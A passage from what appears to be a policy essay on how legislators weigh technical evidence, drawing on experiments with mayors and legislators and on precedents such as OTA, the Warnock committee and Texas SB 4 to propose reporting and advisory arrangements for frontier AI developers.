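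These figures also show that a simple count of uptake can overstate the effect of advice. Roughly four in ten of the towns whose mayors attended would have been following the advice, and an advisory body could have claimed them all as successes. But about three in ten of the attending towns would probably have been sending reminders anyway. The invitation itself had a smaller effect, about 4 percentage points, because most of the invited mayors did not come.

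In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, and then saw the result of a real study. On average, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's result. They gave more weight to larger studies, but not nearly as much as statistical theory would justify. One study had almost 11 times as many participants as another, but the officials gave it less than twice the relative weight. A legislator might similarly give an AI test with a few dozen runs almost as much weight as one with several thousand, unless someone explains the difference.

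Reminder letters are easy to adopt because they are cheap, hardly anyone objects to them, and a mayor can introduce them without winning a vote. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that the letters existed, and that a recommendation without any research might have worked as well.

Technical evidence also competes with political information. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending plans in 2008 and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Legislators could similarly follow a good opinion poll over an AI working group's advice, even if the group is right about the risks.

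### What carries over to AI

SB 4's best idea was to require companies to report basic facts for independent scientists to study. This should be easier in one respect with frontier developers, because there are so few. The oil researchers had to work out what was happening across hundreds of wells a month, whereas an AI group could question every large developer in the country and notice immediately if one didn't answer.

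AI developers' answers would be harder to check than oil companies' answers. An oil company's report can be compared with other agencies' records, and a scientist can sample the water. A test that a developer ran on an unreleased model may leave no record outside the company. There are also too few developers for averages to mean much. Checking their answers therefore requires outside evaluators with access to the companies, whereas the oil study could rely more on comparing datasets.

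Studies as long as OTA's would be too slow for frontier models. An 18-month assessment that began on the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53 would not end until March 2027, long after newer models had overtaken the ones it started with. A group studying what models can do would need to publish short updates every few months, and legislatures should either wait for its findings before writing rules or set a date for revising the rules.

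Slower advice still makes sense for questions that do not change with each model. A committee could reasonably spend a year on whether employers should have to explain why they rejected an applicant, because that is a question about fairness. Warnock's 14-day limit on embryo research lasted because it depended on how an embryo develops rather than on laboratory equipment. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model is closer to a rule about equipment. A duty to report whenever an AI agent affects someone outside the company without their consent would probably last longer, since it doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model.

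AI has no obvious equivalent of the primitive streak, the embryonic structure that Britain's Warnock committee used to justify a 14-day limit on embryo research. Britain took six years to turn the committee's 1984 report into law, which would be far too long for AI. Britain could wait partly because embryo research was moving slowly and scientists accepted a voluntary licensing body. A legislature still arguing about AI could pass the less controversial measures first, as Parliament did when it banned commercial surrogacy in 1985.

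OTA's board is worth copying. A small board of legislators from both parties, with the power to subpoena documents and keep trade secrets out of published reports, would have more authority over a developer than any of the state task forces had. To keep the board from losing its funding, as OTA did in 1995, its rules should let the minority party start studies without asking a committee chair.

The experiments suggest that a legislature's own staff should present developers' information to members while they are still deciding whether to support a bill. Members have good reason to discount what a company's lobbyist tells them, even if it is true. Briefings on AI will probably change fewer votes than the briefings on veterans did, because members also hear from the well-funded opponents of AI bills.

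Neutral staff could also make a developer's mistakes more persuasive. Legislators who would doubt a figure from Anthropic or OpenAI may accept it from their own staff, so the staff should explain where each figure came from and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.
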